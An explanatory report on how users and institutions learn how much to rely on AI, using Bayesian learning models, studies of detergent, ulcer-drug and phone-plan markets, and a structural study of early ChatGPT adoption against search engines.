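# How public and institutional reliance on AI will change as users learn

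## How people learn whether a product can be relied on

People and organisations usually start using an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they know how often it is right. They learn something about its accuracy by using it, and may then use it more, use it less or drop it. A forecast of how much the public, firms and governments will rely on AI therefore depends partly on whether this learning leads reliance to settle at the right level, and how soon.

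Economists call a product an experience good if buyers learn its quality mainly by using it, as they do with a restaurant meal. The idea dates from a 1970 paper by Phillip Nelson, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) extends it to generative AI, the software that writes text, code and images on request. An AI tool may be good at one task and poor at another that looks much the same, so users have to learn how reliable it is at each task. The basic learning model ignores this variation and treats quality as one number.

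### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance means giving an AI system a task or acting on its output. It is behaviour, so an observer can count it. Trust is what a person believes or says about how dependable the system is. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See link trust to reliance in steps: beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there isn't enough time to switch it on.

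Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it really is. People can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

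For the purpose of a forecast, over-reliance means using AI where it does worse than the alternative, and under-reliance means not using it where it does better. Experimenters often use a stricter definition that counts accepting any wrong answer as over-reliance. By that standard, a person who always follows an adviser that is right 95 times in 100 over-relies five times, even though always following it may be their best option.

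Most experiments have people answer a question, see what the AI recommends, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this design in 20 of them. Suppose a participant answers 100 questions. Her first answer matches the AI's on 70, and she switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 30. Her agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is 82%. Her switch fraction, the share of answers she changed after seeing the advice, is 12%. The agreement fraction overstates her reliance on the AI, because 70 of the 82 matching answers already matched before she saw the advice. When the answer is a quantity, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure, divided by the distance between that figure and the person's first answer. Someone who guesses 100,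 sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of one half.

None of these measures shows whether she was right to change her answer. To find that out, the researcher needs to know the correct answers and count how often she took good advice when her first answer was wrong, and how often she rejected bad advice when her first answer was right.

Researchers measure beliefs by asking people about them. Someone who says an assistant is right 90% of the time, when it is right 70% of the time, overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Researchers also ask people for their opinion on a question before and after they see a recommendation. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of these before-and-after opinions. People hardly changed their opinion when the AI confirmed an extreme view they already held,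 and changed it more when the AI contradicted one. The same adviser can therefore look influential or ignored depending on what its users thought beforehand.

Reliance is harder to measure with chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and that a user may keep one sentence of a reply and discard the next. They propose measuring how much of the AI's text survives into the final draft and how its influence changes from turn to turn. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed recruited novices, who may have had little reason to care whether the adviser was any good. Most of the studies also scored each interaction separately and few followed reliance as it developed, so a model of learning has to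 supply much of what these experiments leave out.

### How a belief changes with use

The standard model comes from Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's 1996 work. *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2015) sets out its simplest version, in which the user learns about a product only by using it.

The user begins with a prior belief, which has two parts: a best guess about the product's quality, and a degree of doubt about that guess. Doubt takes the form of a variance, v. Each use then yields a signal, equal to the true quality plus some noise with variance s. The noise is there because occasions differ. A cleaning product removes most stains and fails on a few, and one trial cannot tell the buyer which kind of stain is the rule. After one use, Bayes' rule gives

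new belief = (v × signal + s × old belief) / (v + s)

This is a precision-weighted average: the signal and the old belief each count in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The user's doubt also shrinks, to 1/(1/v + 1/s). After n uses the belief is

(n × v × average signal + s × prior guess) / (n × v + s)

Suppose a user expects an AI translation tool to deserve 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points (so v is 100). Single translations vary around the tool's true quality with a standard deviation of 20 (so s is 400). If the first translation deserves 40, the user's belief falls only to 64, because one poor translation is weak evidence. Four translations averaging 40 would bring it down to 55. If the standard deviation of single translations were 40 instead, the first bad one would lower the belief by less than two points, and it would take 16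 translations averaging 40 to bring it down to 55.

The ratio of s to v determines how fast people learn. It is the number of uses at which experience weighs as much as the prior, which is 4 in this example and 16 when the results are noisier. People learn slowly when each use gives them little information or when they were very sure to begin with, and someone who sees only their choices may find it hard to tell which is the reason.

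Many AI outputs are simply right or wrong, and for these the update is easier still. Let p be the accuracy the user expects, and let S be the weight of that expectation, measured in trials. After c successes and f failures the user's belief is

(S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

The user starts as if they had already watched S trials, a share p of them successful. S plays the same role as the ratio of s to v in the other formula. Statisticians call this method a beta–Bernoulli update. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) similarly uses a beta distribution to track a person's trust after each task a robot completes, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses the update as a benchmark for how people revise their view of an AI's accuracy.

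Both formulas give every signal the same weight, so a failure on the first day counts as much as one last week. Some later models give older experiences less weight.

### A worked example

A user expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of 20 trials. The assistant is actually right 70% of the time. After n trials, the user's estimate is too high by an average of 400/(20 + n) percentage points.

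| Trials | Successes, on average | Belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% | 20 points |
| 20 | 14 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60 | 42 | 75% | 5 points |
| 180 | 126 | 72% | 2 points |

The first 20 trials remove half of the error, and the next 40 remove another quarter. Each further halving takes twice as many trials as the one before. Someone who uses the assistant five times a day completes the trials in the last row in 36 days, while someone who uses it once a week needs about three and a half years.

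These figures are averages, and individual users' results will vary by chance. After 20 trials, about one user in nine will have seen at least 17 successes and will still estimate the product's accuracy at 87.5% or more. About as many will have seen 11 or fewer, and their estimates will be close to the true accuracy or slightly below it. Two people who start with the same expectations and use the same product can therefore disagree about it even if neither has reasoned badly.

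Whether the remaining error matters depends on the alternative. If the user working alone is right 65% of the time, the assistant is the better choice, and believing it is right 90% of the time does not harm the decision. If the user alone is right 75% of the time, the assistant is the worse choice, but it looks better until the belief has fallen to 75%, which takes 60 trials on average. Using the assistant lowers accuracy by five percentage points in each of those trials, which adds up to three extra errors. With an alternative at 72%, the mistake lasts for 180 trials and causes 3.6 extra errors; with one at 80%, it lasts for 20 trials and causes two. Over-reliance therefore lasts longest when the two options are nearly equal and each use does little damage. This is mildly reassuring for routine work, but not for work where one error can be ruinous.

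People may learn more slowly than the formula implies. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares 3,430 belief revisions with those prescribed by Bayes' rule. Participants moved in the right direction but covered only 52% of the prescribed distance. Under a more lenient version of the benchmark, with 5,670 revisions, the figure was 47%. If the user in the example always moved half the prescribed distance from their current belief, the gap would still be 10 points after 60 trials and about 6 after 180. It would take about 2,000 trials to narrow to 2 points.

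That extrapolation deserves some caution, because a user who seems to update by half the expected amount may just have a stronger prior than the researcher assumed. A user whose prior is worth 20 trials moves 1/21 of the way towards the first outcome. A researcher who took the prior to be worth 10 trials would expect 1/11, and would record the user as moving about half as far as expected. *The Belief Update Gate* uses a default prior weight of 10 trials for some participants, and repeats its analysis with 5 and 20 to check whether the choice drives the result. A strong prior and a habit of updating by half can lead to similar forecasts at first, but the forecasts diverge as outcomes accumulate, because the prior loses influence while the habit keeps slowing the user down.

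### From belief to choice

A user's belief about a product affects reliance only when the user chooses between the product and an alternative, such as a rival product, a colleague, or doing the work by hand. In the simplest case, the user picks whichever looks better. Two other considerations also influence the choice, in opposite directions.

One is risk aversion. In the version Ching and colleagues present, the user values a product, before price, at

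perceived quality – (r/2) × (remaining doubt + noise)

where r measures dislike of risk. Suppose an unfamiliar tool looks like an 80, with a variance of 100 around that guess, and a familiar method is known to be a 78. Let single results be equally noisy for both, so that the noise cancels out. With r at 0.05 the doubt costs the new tool 2.5 points, and the user stays with the familiar method although it looks slightly worse. From outside this resembles loyalty or stubbornness. Use removes the penalty, because doubt falls with every signal, though the noise itself never goes away.

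The penalty for uncertainty about a system's accuracy doesn't apply to a single task that comes out right or wrong, because only the expected accuracy matters. An estimate of 80% is worth the same whether it is firm or shaky. Uncertainty starts to matter when someone commits to many tasks at once, as a hospital does when it signs a year-long contract, because a system that turned out to be unexpectedly poor would perform poorly across all of them.

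But trying a product also has value as a way to learn about it, which *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013) calls the gain from trial. Besides the result itself, the user gets information that can improve later choices. This information cannot have negative value to a rational user, who is free to ignore it and choose as before. It can help even when the new product proves inferior, since the user then knows better how much cheaper it would have to be to be worth choosing.

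Noise in the results can greatly reduce the value of trying an assistant. In a simple example, an assistant is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate, and the user's own method is 75% accurate. The assistant's expected accuracy is 70%, so a user who considers only today's task will not use it. Trying it once lowers expected accuracy on that task by five points. If that one try revealed the assistant's true accuracy, the user would have a 50% chance of gaining 15 points on every later task. The expected gain would be 7.5 points per task, so a single later task would more than make up for the loss. But one try shows only whether one answer was correct. A correct answer raises the assistant's expected accuracy to just 75.7%, barely above the user's own method, and a wrong answer sends the user back to that method. The expected gain is then only half a point per later task. If the user learned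 nothing more after the first try, it would take ten later tasks to break even.

Forward-looking users take into account the value of what they will learn from using a product, so they experiment on purpose. Myopic users learn only from what they would have used anyway. *A Simple Method to Estimate the Roles of Learning* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2014) presents a test to tell them apart. The doubt that will remain after a purchase doesn't affect how good the purchase is today, so if the prospect of reducing that doubt makes people more willing to buy, they must be looking ahead. Data on nappy purchases showed signs that buyers were doing this.

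Willingness to experiment matters most among people who expect too little of AI. People who expect too much of a tool use it and see evidence that corrects their mistake. Those who expect too little and see no point in experimenting never get that evidence, so they can stay wrong indefinitely, which is known as a belief trap.

### Predicting what nobody has tried yet

A forecast that extends the curve of monthly AI user numbers, without modelling how people learn, can fail when conditions change. Ching and colleagues give the example of shops that put nappies on sale most Fridays, so parents learn to buy on Fridays. An analyst who fits that pattern predicts sales well until the shops start choosing the sale day at random. The parents then change their habit, and the fitted pattern no longer predicts sales. Economists call this problem the Lucas–Marschak critique.

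Researchers use structural learning models to try to explain the habit. They infer people's preferences and changing beliefs from their choices, then simulate what the same people would choose under new conditions. In *What Have We Learned from Structural Models?*, Blundell distinguishes these models by their ability to predict the effects of untried policies. He says this requires researchers to specify the whole decision, which takes better measurement and stronger assumptions.

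Suppose a regulator is considering making the assistant's vendor publish a test in which the assistant answered 70 of 100 typical questions correctly. The learning model can include this result as extra evidence, but a trend line cannot. If users give each test question the weight of a trial of their own, their belief falls from 90% to about 73% before they have used the assistant. If they give the whole test the weight of 20 trials, their belief falls to 80%. The model does not determine which weight is right, so the regulator would need to measure how much weight users give the test.

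Purchase records don't show what people believe about a product, so researchers infer those beliefs by comparing buyers with different amounts of experience. Experienced buyers' choices show what the product is like once people know it, and the difference between their choices and those of new buyers shows what new buyers expect. If people's behaviour changes sharply after a single use, they must have been unsure about the product beforehand and learned a lot from using it.

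However, choice data alone cannot prove that people learned, as Ching and colleagues point out in their 2013 survey, because a sufficiently elaborate pattern of fixed differences in taste could have produced the same choices. Heavy users of an AI tool may have learned that it is good, or they may be people who would have liked it from the first day. Choice data can't distinguish these explanations without assumptions about the form of learning and taste. Erdem and Keane also had trouble estimating what buyers expected before they had any experience, so they assumed that the average expectation equaled the average true quality. That may be reasonable for detergent, but for AI it would rule out initial overconfidence, one of the main things a forecaster wants to know about. Ching and colleagues recommend measuring people's beliefs directly, which surveys of AI users can do cheaply.

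Even a well-estimated model can fail under conditions unlike any in the data used to estimate it. The practical test is to compare its predictions about the effects of several different changes with what actually happens.

### Four assumptions

In the worked example experience always wins in the end. That result depends on conditions that people using AI often do not meet.

Users have to see the outcomes to learn from them. A programmer finds out at once if code will not run, but a person who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may not learn for years whether the advice was good, if ever. Ibrahim and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for a correct answer in emotional support and life advice, so there may be nothing to enter under c or f. Checking only some answers still allows learning but slows it. A user who verifies one answer in ten needs 1,800 uses to collect the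 180 outcomes in the last row of the table.

Signals also have to be unbiased, meaning that on average they make the product look neither better nor worse than it is. Errors that users mistake for successes bias the signals, and they do more harm than missing outcomes. If a user notices only half of an assistant's errors and counts the rest as correct, an assistant that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 85% of the time. The user's estimate then settles at 85%, and each further use makes the user more confident in it. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that fluent, confident prose makes such errors hard to spot.

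The formulas assume that a product's quality stays fixed, and they never discard old evidence. This is sensible for a detergent but less so for software that its maker replaces every few months.

Finally, the model assumes that people who think less of a product will use it less, other things being equal. Often other things are not equal. An employer may require the tool, or a deadline may leave no time for anything else. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on students who were openly sceptical of AI and complained of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, and relied less on the human experts they trusted more, because asking a machine was socially easier. The evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it is better at explaining why this happens than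 at showing how common it is. But a learning model based on those students' stated opinions would have greatly underestimated their use of AI.

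## Detergents, medicines and phone plans

Economists fitted learning models to markets with long purchase records before researchers used these models to study the choice between ChatGPT and search engines. Buyers of detergents, ulcer drugs and phone plans differ in how quickly they find out whether they chose well, so these markets suggest how quickly AI users might learn and what errors they might make.

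### Detergent

Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, estimated their model on purchases of liquid detergent. Their sample, which Ching and colleagues describe, was 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Scanners recorded the households' purchases between 1986 and 1988, and for the last 51 weeks meters on their televisions recorded which adverts they saw. Erdem and Keane fitted the model to those 51 weeks and used the earlier purchases to estimate how well each household already knew each brand. Three of the seven brands came onto the market during the period, so the households knew some brands well and others hardly at all.

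The records don't show whether each wash went well, so Erdem and Keane used a method called simulated maximum likelihood. The computer starts with trial values for the unknowns, such as the quality of each brand, the households' initial doubt, the noise in a single wash and the dislike of risk. It then generates a good or bad experience for each purchase a household made, and an impression from each advert. The update rule turns these into weekly beliefs, which give a probability of buying each brand. Multiplying the probabilities of the household's actual purchases gives the probability of its purchase history if those had been its experiences.

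The computer repeats this with many invented series and averages the results. If a household tried a brand once and never went back, for example, the series with a bad first wash contribute most to its average, because they make those purchases more likely. The computer does the same for every household, then adjusts the trial values and starts again until it finds the values that make the recorded purchases most likely.

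The estimates imply that households had fairly firm expectations even of new brands, and that seeing an advert gave them much less information than using the detergent for one wash. Erdem and Keane simulated a campaign that raised a household's weekly chance of seeing an advert for the brand Surf from 23% to 70%. Surf's market share hardly changed for about four months, but the effect was substantial after seven or eight. It was larger still for an imaginary new brand with the same characteristics, because households had more to learn about it. An older type of model, which gives most weight to recent adverts and purchases, showed no significant effect of advertising in the same data. Someone who measured the public's response to a campaign about AI after only a month could also miss its effect.

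The households also disliked risk, which made them reluctant to buy unfamiliar brands. Loyalty to a detergent can therefore develop through use, even without an initial preference for it.

Erdem and Keane found less evidence that households tried brands in order to learn about them. Their model fitted only slightly better with forward-looking households than with myopic ones, and the two versions gave similar predictions. The data also provided little information about how much households cared about the future. The estimated weekly discount factor, the weight on next week relative to this week, was 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02. Erdem and Keane therefore fixed it at 0.995, which gives a benefit one year away 77% of the weight of a benefit today. A value of 0.98, about one standard error below the estimate, would give it only 35%. Ching and colleagues point out that detergent buyers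 have little to gain from experimenting because they already know roughly what to expect. People are probably less sure about a new kind of AI tool, so they may experiment more.

### Ulcer drugs

A patient in pain can tell fairly soon whether a drug helps. *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand* (Crawford and Shum, 2005) examines 98,634 prescriptions for anti-ulcer drugs that 34,972 patients in Rome received between June 1990 and December 1992. Patients rarely switched drugs. Those taking ranitidine, the market leader, got it again at their next prescription 94% of the time.

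In the model, each drug can relieve symptoms and speed recovery, and both effects vary from patient to patient. The doctor diagnoses the patient's type of illness, chooses a drug and revises the choice as results come in. Crawford and Shum treat the doctor and patient as one decision-maker, so the model leaves out any conflict of interest between them.

For a mildly ill patient on ranitidine, a single prescription reduces the variance of the belief about symptom relief from 2.48 to 0.70, a fall of over 70%. The ratio of signal noise to initial variance is about 0.4, so the result of one prescription gets two and a half times as much weight as the doctor and patient's prior expectations. Even for famotidine, the drug with the most variable results, the ratio is below 0.8. Learning about recovery is somewhat slower, with a ratio of roughly 1, so the first prescription removes about half of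 the initial variance. In the earlier example of a translation tool, the ratio was 4.

Crawford and Shum then simulated 5,000 patients under different conditions and scored each patient's welfare over the whole treatment. A cured patient scores zero, and illness and drug costs lower the score.

| Condition | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Patients know how well each drug suits them | −26.4 |
| Patients learn from use, as in the estimated model | −28.7 |
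| Patients must stay on their first drug | −30.6 |
| Doctors cannot diagnose the type of illness | −31.9 |

Crawford and Shum conclude that learning brings patients close to the result they would get with full information, and the remaining gap is only about 8%. But being free to switch drugs closes slightly less than half of the gap between staying on the first drug and having full information. Losing the diagnosis does more harm than losing the chance to switch. If AI tools are similar, good advice on which tasks to give them could be more valuable than the freedom to experiment.

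In the simulation, giving patients full information also cuts ranitidine's market share from 60% to 22%. Its lead therefore comes mostly from uncertainty, because patients start on it and are then reluctant to risk a change. A popular AI assistant could keep users in the same way without being the best one for them.

Doctors as a group learned more slowly than individual patients. Omeprazole, a new type of drug, entered the market in 1990, and in Crawford and Shum's model, doctors' shared expectation of it could change every six months. The expected effect on recovery in mildly ill patients started slightly below zero and took about a year to reach its final level, though the early estimates are imprecise and the timing is uncertain. Still, one patient's results are weak evidence of how a drug works in other patients, so a profession has to pool many such results before its starting expectations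 change.

### Phone plans

Phone customers have to learn about the company's service and about their own calling habits. *A Model of Consumer Learning for Service Quality and Usage* (Iyengar, Ansari and Gupta, 2007) estimated both kinds of learning from the monthly bills of one mobile phone company. Customers did over 90% of their learning about service quality in their first five encounters with the service. In a simulation, learning raised the average customer's lifetime value to the company by about 35%, or $75, mainly because more customers stayed. With learning, customers also wasted fewer of the minutes they had paid for.

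People can be less successful at learning about their own habits. In *Cellular Service Demand*, Grubb and Osborne (2015) studied US university students' mobile phone bills from 2002 to 2004. They found that the students underestimated how much their calling would vary and paid little attention to the minutes they had already used.

Customers can lose money by being too sure of how much they will call. Suppose a customer calls for 250 minutes in half of all months and 450 minutes in the other half. She knows that her average is 350, but wrongly expects to stay between 330 and 370 every month, so she chooses a plan with 400 minutes for $40. If extra minutes cost 40 cents each, she pays $20 extra in each 450-minute month, and the plan costs her $50 a month on average. A plan with 500 minutes for $45 would have saved her an average of $5 a month.

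Grubb and Osborne estimate that this overconfidence cost customers $76 a year. They then simulated a rule requiring companies to alert customers who had used up their minutes. University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings* says such alerts would likely save each student about $103 a year, but adds that companies try to recover lost fees elsewhere. When Grubb and Osborne accounted for companies changing their prices, they found that the alerts would have left the average customer $33 a year worse off. If customers had not been overconfident, the alerts would have had little or no effect.

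So correcting a mistake doesn't always help the people who make it, because sellers can respond. AI users can make a similar mistake. They may know an assistant's average accuracy but underestimate how much it varies between tasks, and set aside too little time for checking. A few weeks of use can give them a fair idea of the average without including the tasks the assistant does worst.

Phone customers can correct some of their mistakes if they have enough time. Ching and colleagues cite Miravete's study of a 1986 experiment with telephone tariffs in Kentucky, in which customers learned how much they actually called and switched plans to reduce their bills. Earlier studies, which covered shorter periods, had suggested that many customers were irrational.

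### Learning from other people

People rarely buy the same book twice, so they rely on evidence other than their own experience of it. *Modeling Consumer Learning from Online Product Reviews* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2013) analysed 1,919 book purchases by 243 users of an American review website. In their model, a reader considering a horror novel combines her experience of other horror novels with the reviews of this one. She gives the reviews more weight if past reviews have matched her own opinions. After finishing each book, she compares her rating with the average review, and a large difference makes her trust reviews less next time.

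The readers learned more from reviews of a title than from their own experience of its genre. They had no experience of the book itself, so this doesn't mean that reviews are better than direct experience. Similarly, someone who has used an AI assistant for letters and wants to know whether it can do contracts may learn more from a colleague's report about contracts than from her own success with letters. The sample probably overstates the influence of reviews, because it consists of frequent buyers in a programme that urged them to write reviews.

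More reviews help only up to a point. In the model, the average of n reviews predicts a reader's own rating with an error variance of

(1 + 1/n) × d

where d measures how much tastes differ. One review gives an error variance of 2d, and ten reviews reduce it to 1.1d. A million more can't bring it below d, because the reader may simply like different books. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a website with fake reviews. Readers there became less certain about the books, and genuine praise had less influence on what they bought.

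People learn less when they can see what others chose but not how those choices turned out. Ching and colleagues describe a study by Zhang of American patients waiting for a kidney transplant. A patient who is offered a kidney knows that everyone ahead in the queue refused it, and may take this as a sign that the kidney is poor. In Zhang's simulations, patients accepted kidneys more slowly than they would have if earlier patients had shared what they knew. Figures on how many companies use an AI product are similarly limited because they don't show whether the product worked.

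### The identification problem

Researchers who see only people's choices often can't tell which combination of beliefs and preferences produced them. This is the identification problem, and the formulas from the previous section show how serious it can be.

Suppose two people are deciding whether to use a tool whose true quality is 80. The first expects exactly 80 but dislikes risk, and her doubt lowers the tool's value to her by 2.5 points. The second doesn't mind risk but is too pessimistic and expects 77.5. Both therefore value the tool at 77.5, assuming the alternative is equally noisy, so that the noise cancels out. As they use the tool, the first person's penalty shrinks because her doubt falls, and the second person's pessimism shrinks because evidence comes in. If they began with the same amount of doubt, both shrink at the same rate, so their average valuations stay equal however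 long they use the tool. With a noise-to-doubt ratio of 4, both value it at 78 on average after one use and at 78.75 after four.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change these users' behavior. Publishing the tool's true average quality would help the pessimist but not the cautious user, who already estimates it correctly. A guarantee against bad results would appeal mainly to the cautious user.

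Crawford and Shum separate the two explanations by assuming that doctors' expectations are right on average, so good and bad surprises balance out. Under this assumption, if patients are much more likely to take a drug after trying it once, it must be because they dislike uncertainty. But if doctors had expected too little of most drugs, pleasant surprises could have produced the same pattern. Crawford and Shum relax the assumption only for omeprazole before July 1992.

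A strong prior is also hard to distinguish from noisy signals, because the average belief depends only on the ratio of the initial variance to the signal variance. The average belief follows the same path with an initial variance of 100 and a signal variance of 400 as it does with 25 and 100. In a large group, the noisier signals would spread people's beliefs out more, but so would differences in taste.

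A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can lead to strange conclusions about their preferences. Ching and colleagues discuss a study of customers who never switched tariffs, in which Goettler and Clay assumed that the customers had accurate expectations and reconsidered their plan every period. Under those assumptions, switching had to cost $208 a month to explain why nobody switched. A simpler explanation is that people seldom think about their tariff.

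Better data can solve part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues knew how readers had rated each book, so they didn't have to invent the readers' experiences. Ching and colleagues describe a study in which computer buyers rated each brand several times before buying. If ratings changed a lot after people read a magazine article, for example, the study's researchers could infer that people considered the article reliable.

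### Predictions outside the sample

A model with many parameters can fit past choices and still predict badly. Erdem and Keane report that their model predicted choices outside the estimation sample better than models that simply give recent purchases more weight, even though theirs does not account for when each use took place.

The evidence from the other markets is weaker. Crawford and Shum tried their model on prescriptions from the first half of 1990 but did not report the results, because many of those patients had probably started treatment before the records began. Even within the sample, the model understated how far patients moved away from a group of older drugs. The group's share fell from 23% of first prescriptions to 10% of fourth, while the model predicted a fall from 21% to 14%.

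Predicting more choices of the same kind is also easier than predicting the effect of a new policy. Nobody ran Surf's larger campaign or sent the phone alerts in 2002, so there are no real outcomes to compare with those simulations. The $33 figure depends on the model being right about how customers learn and how companies set prices.

A shock can change how people learn as well as what they believe. Ching and colleagues describe a model of peanut butter sales in Australia, where Kraft had a product safety crisis in 1996. The standard model assumes that buyers know how variable a product is. The model fitted the data better when one very bad experience could change buyers' view of that variability. A serious AI failure might similarly lead people to give less weight to their earlier good results.

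### Habit, taste and learning

In choice data, fixed tastes can look like learning, and critics of learning models say habit can too. If habit explains most of people's reliance on AI, publishing accuracy figures would do little to change how much they rely on it.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi tested this in 2010 with purchases of margarine and frozen orange juice. They reasoned that if buyers were learning, their latest purchase should matter less as they gained experience, because they would have less left to learn. They found no such decline and took this as evidence against learning.

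Ching and colleagues reply that the test could miss real learning. Its equation gives each additional use the same effect however many came before, but in a learning model the effect fades. An inexperienced buyer can also become more likely to buy again after a good purchase and less likely after a bad one, and these effects may cancel out. The reply shows that the test is inconclusive, but it doesn't show that margarine buyers were learning. Ching's two co-authors, Erdem and Keane, have an obvious interest in the model.

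Other comparisons suggest that both sides are partly right. Osborne found signs of both learning and switching costs among detergent buyers. He measured switching costs by how much more likely buyers were to choose the brand they had last bought, which could also reflect habit or a tendency to give recent experience more weight. Doctors also seem to weigh evidence unevenly. A study of asthma drugs found that they gave 7 to 10 times more weight to feedback from patients who had just changed treatment.

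Even stockpiling can resemble learning. An earlier study had explained its data by households storing goods bought at a discount. Erdem, Keane and Sun fitted a learning model to nearly the same data, and it fitted about as well and made very similar predictions. In 2013, researchers lacked the computing power to estimate both mechanisms in full at once.

Ching and colleagues made more progress with nappies, using a simplified model that allowed for both learning and stockpiling. They found that learning was much more important. Parents usually start buying nappies when their first child is born, so researchers know when learning begins and don't have to guess at years of earlier purchases. Records that start with a person's first use of an AI assistant would have the same advantage.

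## ChatGPT against search engines in its first six months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers know the earliest date the public could have begun learning about it. In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) fitted a structural learning model to the next six months, and they published revised estimates in February 2026. Their model resembles Erdem and Keane's model of detergent purchases, with ChatGPT as the new brand and search engines as the familiar one.

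### The records

A data company paid volunteers to install an application that recorded every web address they visited on their main device. Ma and colleagues used the records of 11,752 people in the United States up to 31 May 2023. By then, 1,386 (12%) had opened ChatGPT at least once. The model uses data from the 1,344 who opened it at least twice, starting on the day each person first used ChatGPT or clicked on a news article about it. This gives 134,022 user-days, or about 100 per person.

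On an average day these users made 15.3 searches on Google or Bing and used ChatGPT 1.2 times. A few heavy users raised the ChatGPT average, and on most days people didn't use it. They clicked on news about ChatGPT roughly once in 100 days.

A "use" here means opening the ChatGPT page or starting a new chat. The records don't show whether the answers were good, so the computer has to simulate good and bad experiences, as it did for detergent.

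### How the model works

Each time a user wants information, she chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine. Her chance of choosing ChatGPT is

e^b / (e^b + e^c)

where b is what she currently believes ChatGPT is worth to her and c is what a search engine is worth. If the two are equal, she chooses ChatGPT half the time. If ChatGPT looks one point worse, she chooses it 27% of the time, and if it looks two points worse, 12%. After each use and each news article, she updates b with the precision-weighted average from the standard model.

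Personal characteristics affect both the true value of ChatGPT to a user and the noise in her experiences, which sets how fast she learns.

Ma and colleagues get around the identification problem by assuming that everyone initially expects ChatGPT to be worth zero and that the logarithm of the variance around that guess is 4. The variance is therefore about 55 and the standard deviation 7.4, which is a lot of uncertainty on this scale. With search worth 1.5, for example, a user would choose ChatGPT 99.7% of the time if it turned out one standard deviation better than expected, but only about once in 7,000 searches if it turned out one standard deviation worse.

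People with the same age, job and education can still differ, so the model also sorts users into two hidden classes, with about 79% in class 1. For users with average characteristics, ChatGPT's true value is −0.92 in class 1, where they start out too optimistic, and 0.79 in class 2, where they start out too pessimistic. The classes can be called "early optimists" and "early pessimists", although some individuals in each will not fit the name.

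Ma and colleagues also estimated the model using only data from before 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released its stronger GPT-4 model. In that version, the average early optimist starts by using ChatGPT for 26% of her searches but would use it for only 9% if she knew its true value. The average early pessimist starts at 18% and would rise to 28%. So even the pessimists were right to use a search engine for most searches, though they used ChatGPT too little.

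### Who gained most and who learned fastest

Men, younger people and people in jobs with many tasks suited to language models gained more from each use and learned faster. (One sentence in the paper reverses the result for jobs, but the table of estimates supports the result given here.) People without a college education, non-white people and people who made fewer of their searches in English also gained more from each use but learned more slowly.

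In the estimates from before GPT-4, learning speed differed more by race than by education or gender. White users needed about half as many uses as otherwise similar non-white users to learn the same amount. A college education reduced the number by 13%, and being male by 19%.

Surprisingly, the model's estimates imply that ChatGPT suited college-educated users less well than others, even though they opened it more often. The estimates differ from what visit counts alone would suggest because the model compares ChatGPT with search and allows for people who are still learning. College-educated people may look up more things online, which would raise their visits to both.

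Ma and colleagues suggest that people with less education may find search results harder to navigate and may ask questions that ChatGPT handles better. They have no data on what people asked ChatGPT, so they can't test this.

### Learning speed in numbers

In the model, a baseline user who is an early optimist needs about 3 uses before experience weighs as much as her prior, while an early pessimist needs about 121. A single use removes a quarter of the optimist's initial variance but less than 1% of the pessimist's.

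The baseline user is unusual because the model sets every characteristic to zero. She is a non-white woman under 35 without a college education, her job has no exposure to language models, and she made none of her searches in English, while the average user in the sample made 79% of theirs in English. Using average characteristics instead reduces the pre-GPT-4 estimate for early pessimists from 188 uses to 26.

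Ma and colleagues also describe a typical slow learner and a typical fast learner, both early pessimists. The slow learner, an older, non-white woman without a college education, needs about 145 uses to learn. The fast learner, a younger, college-educated man whose job exposes him more to AI, needs about 8. At the sample's average rate of 1.2 uses a day, learning would take her about four months and him about a week.

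For comparison, after a single prescription of ranitidine, ulcer patients' experience of the drug counted for more than their prior expectations. Patients know whether their pain has gone, but people who ask ChatGPT a question may not know whether the answer is true.

The high figures may also reflect the cautious updating that *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* documents, in which users react too little to evidence they already have. Ma and colleagues' model has no separate term for this caution, so it would treat a cautious user as one whose experiences are very noisy. Clearer feedback would help a user with noisy experiences, but might do less for a cautious one.

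### The belief trap

In simulations, Ma and colleagues found that a few disappointing answers can push even a fast learner into a belief trap. They count a user as trapped if, after a year, her chance of choosing ChatGPT is below 1% of what it would be if she knew its true value. With that knowledge, the average early pessimist would choose it for 28% of her searches, so she counts as trapped below 0.28%. At that threshold, with 16.5 searches a day, she would still use ChatGPT about once every three weeks. Trapped users therefore keep learning, but very slowly, and some will eventually get out.

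In 10,000 simulations of each learner, the slow learner is much more likely than the fast one to end up trapped, even when ChatGPT is worth the same to both.

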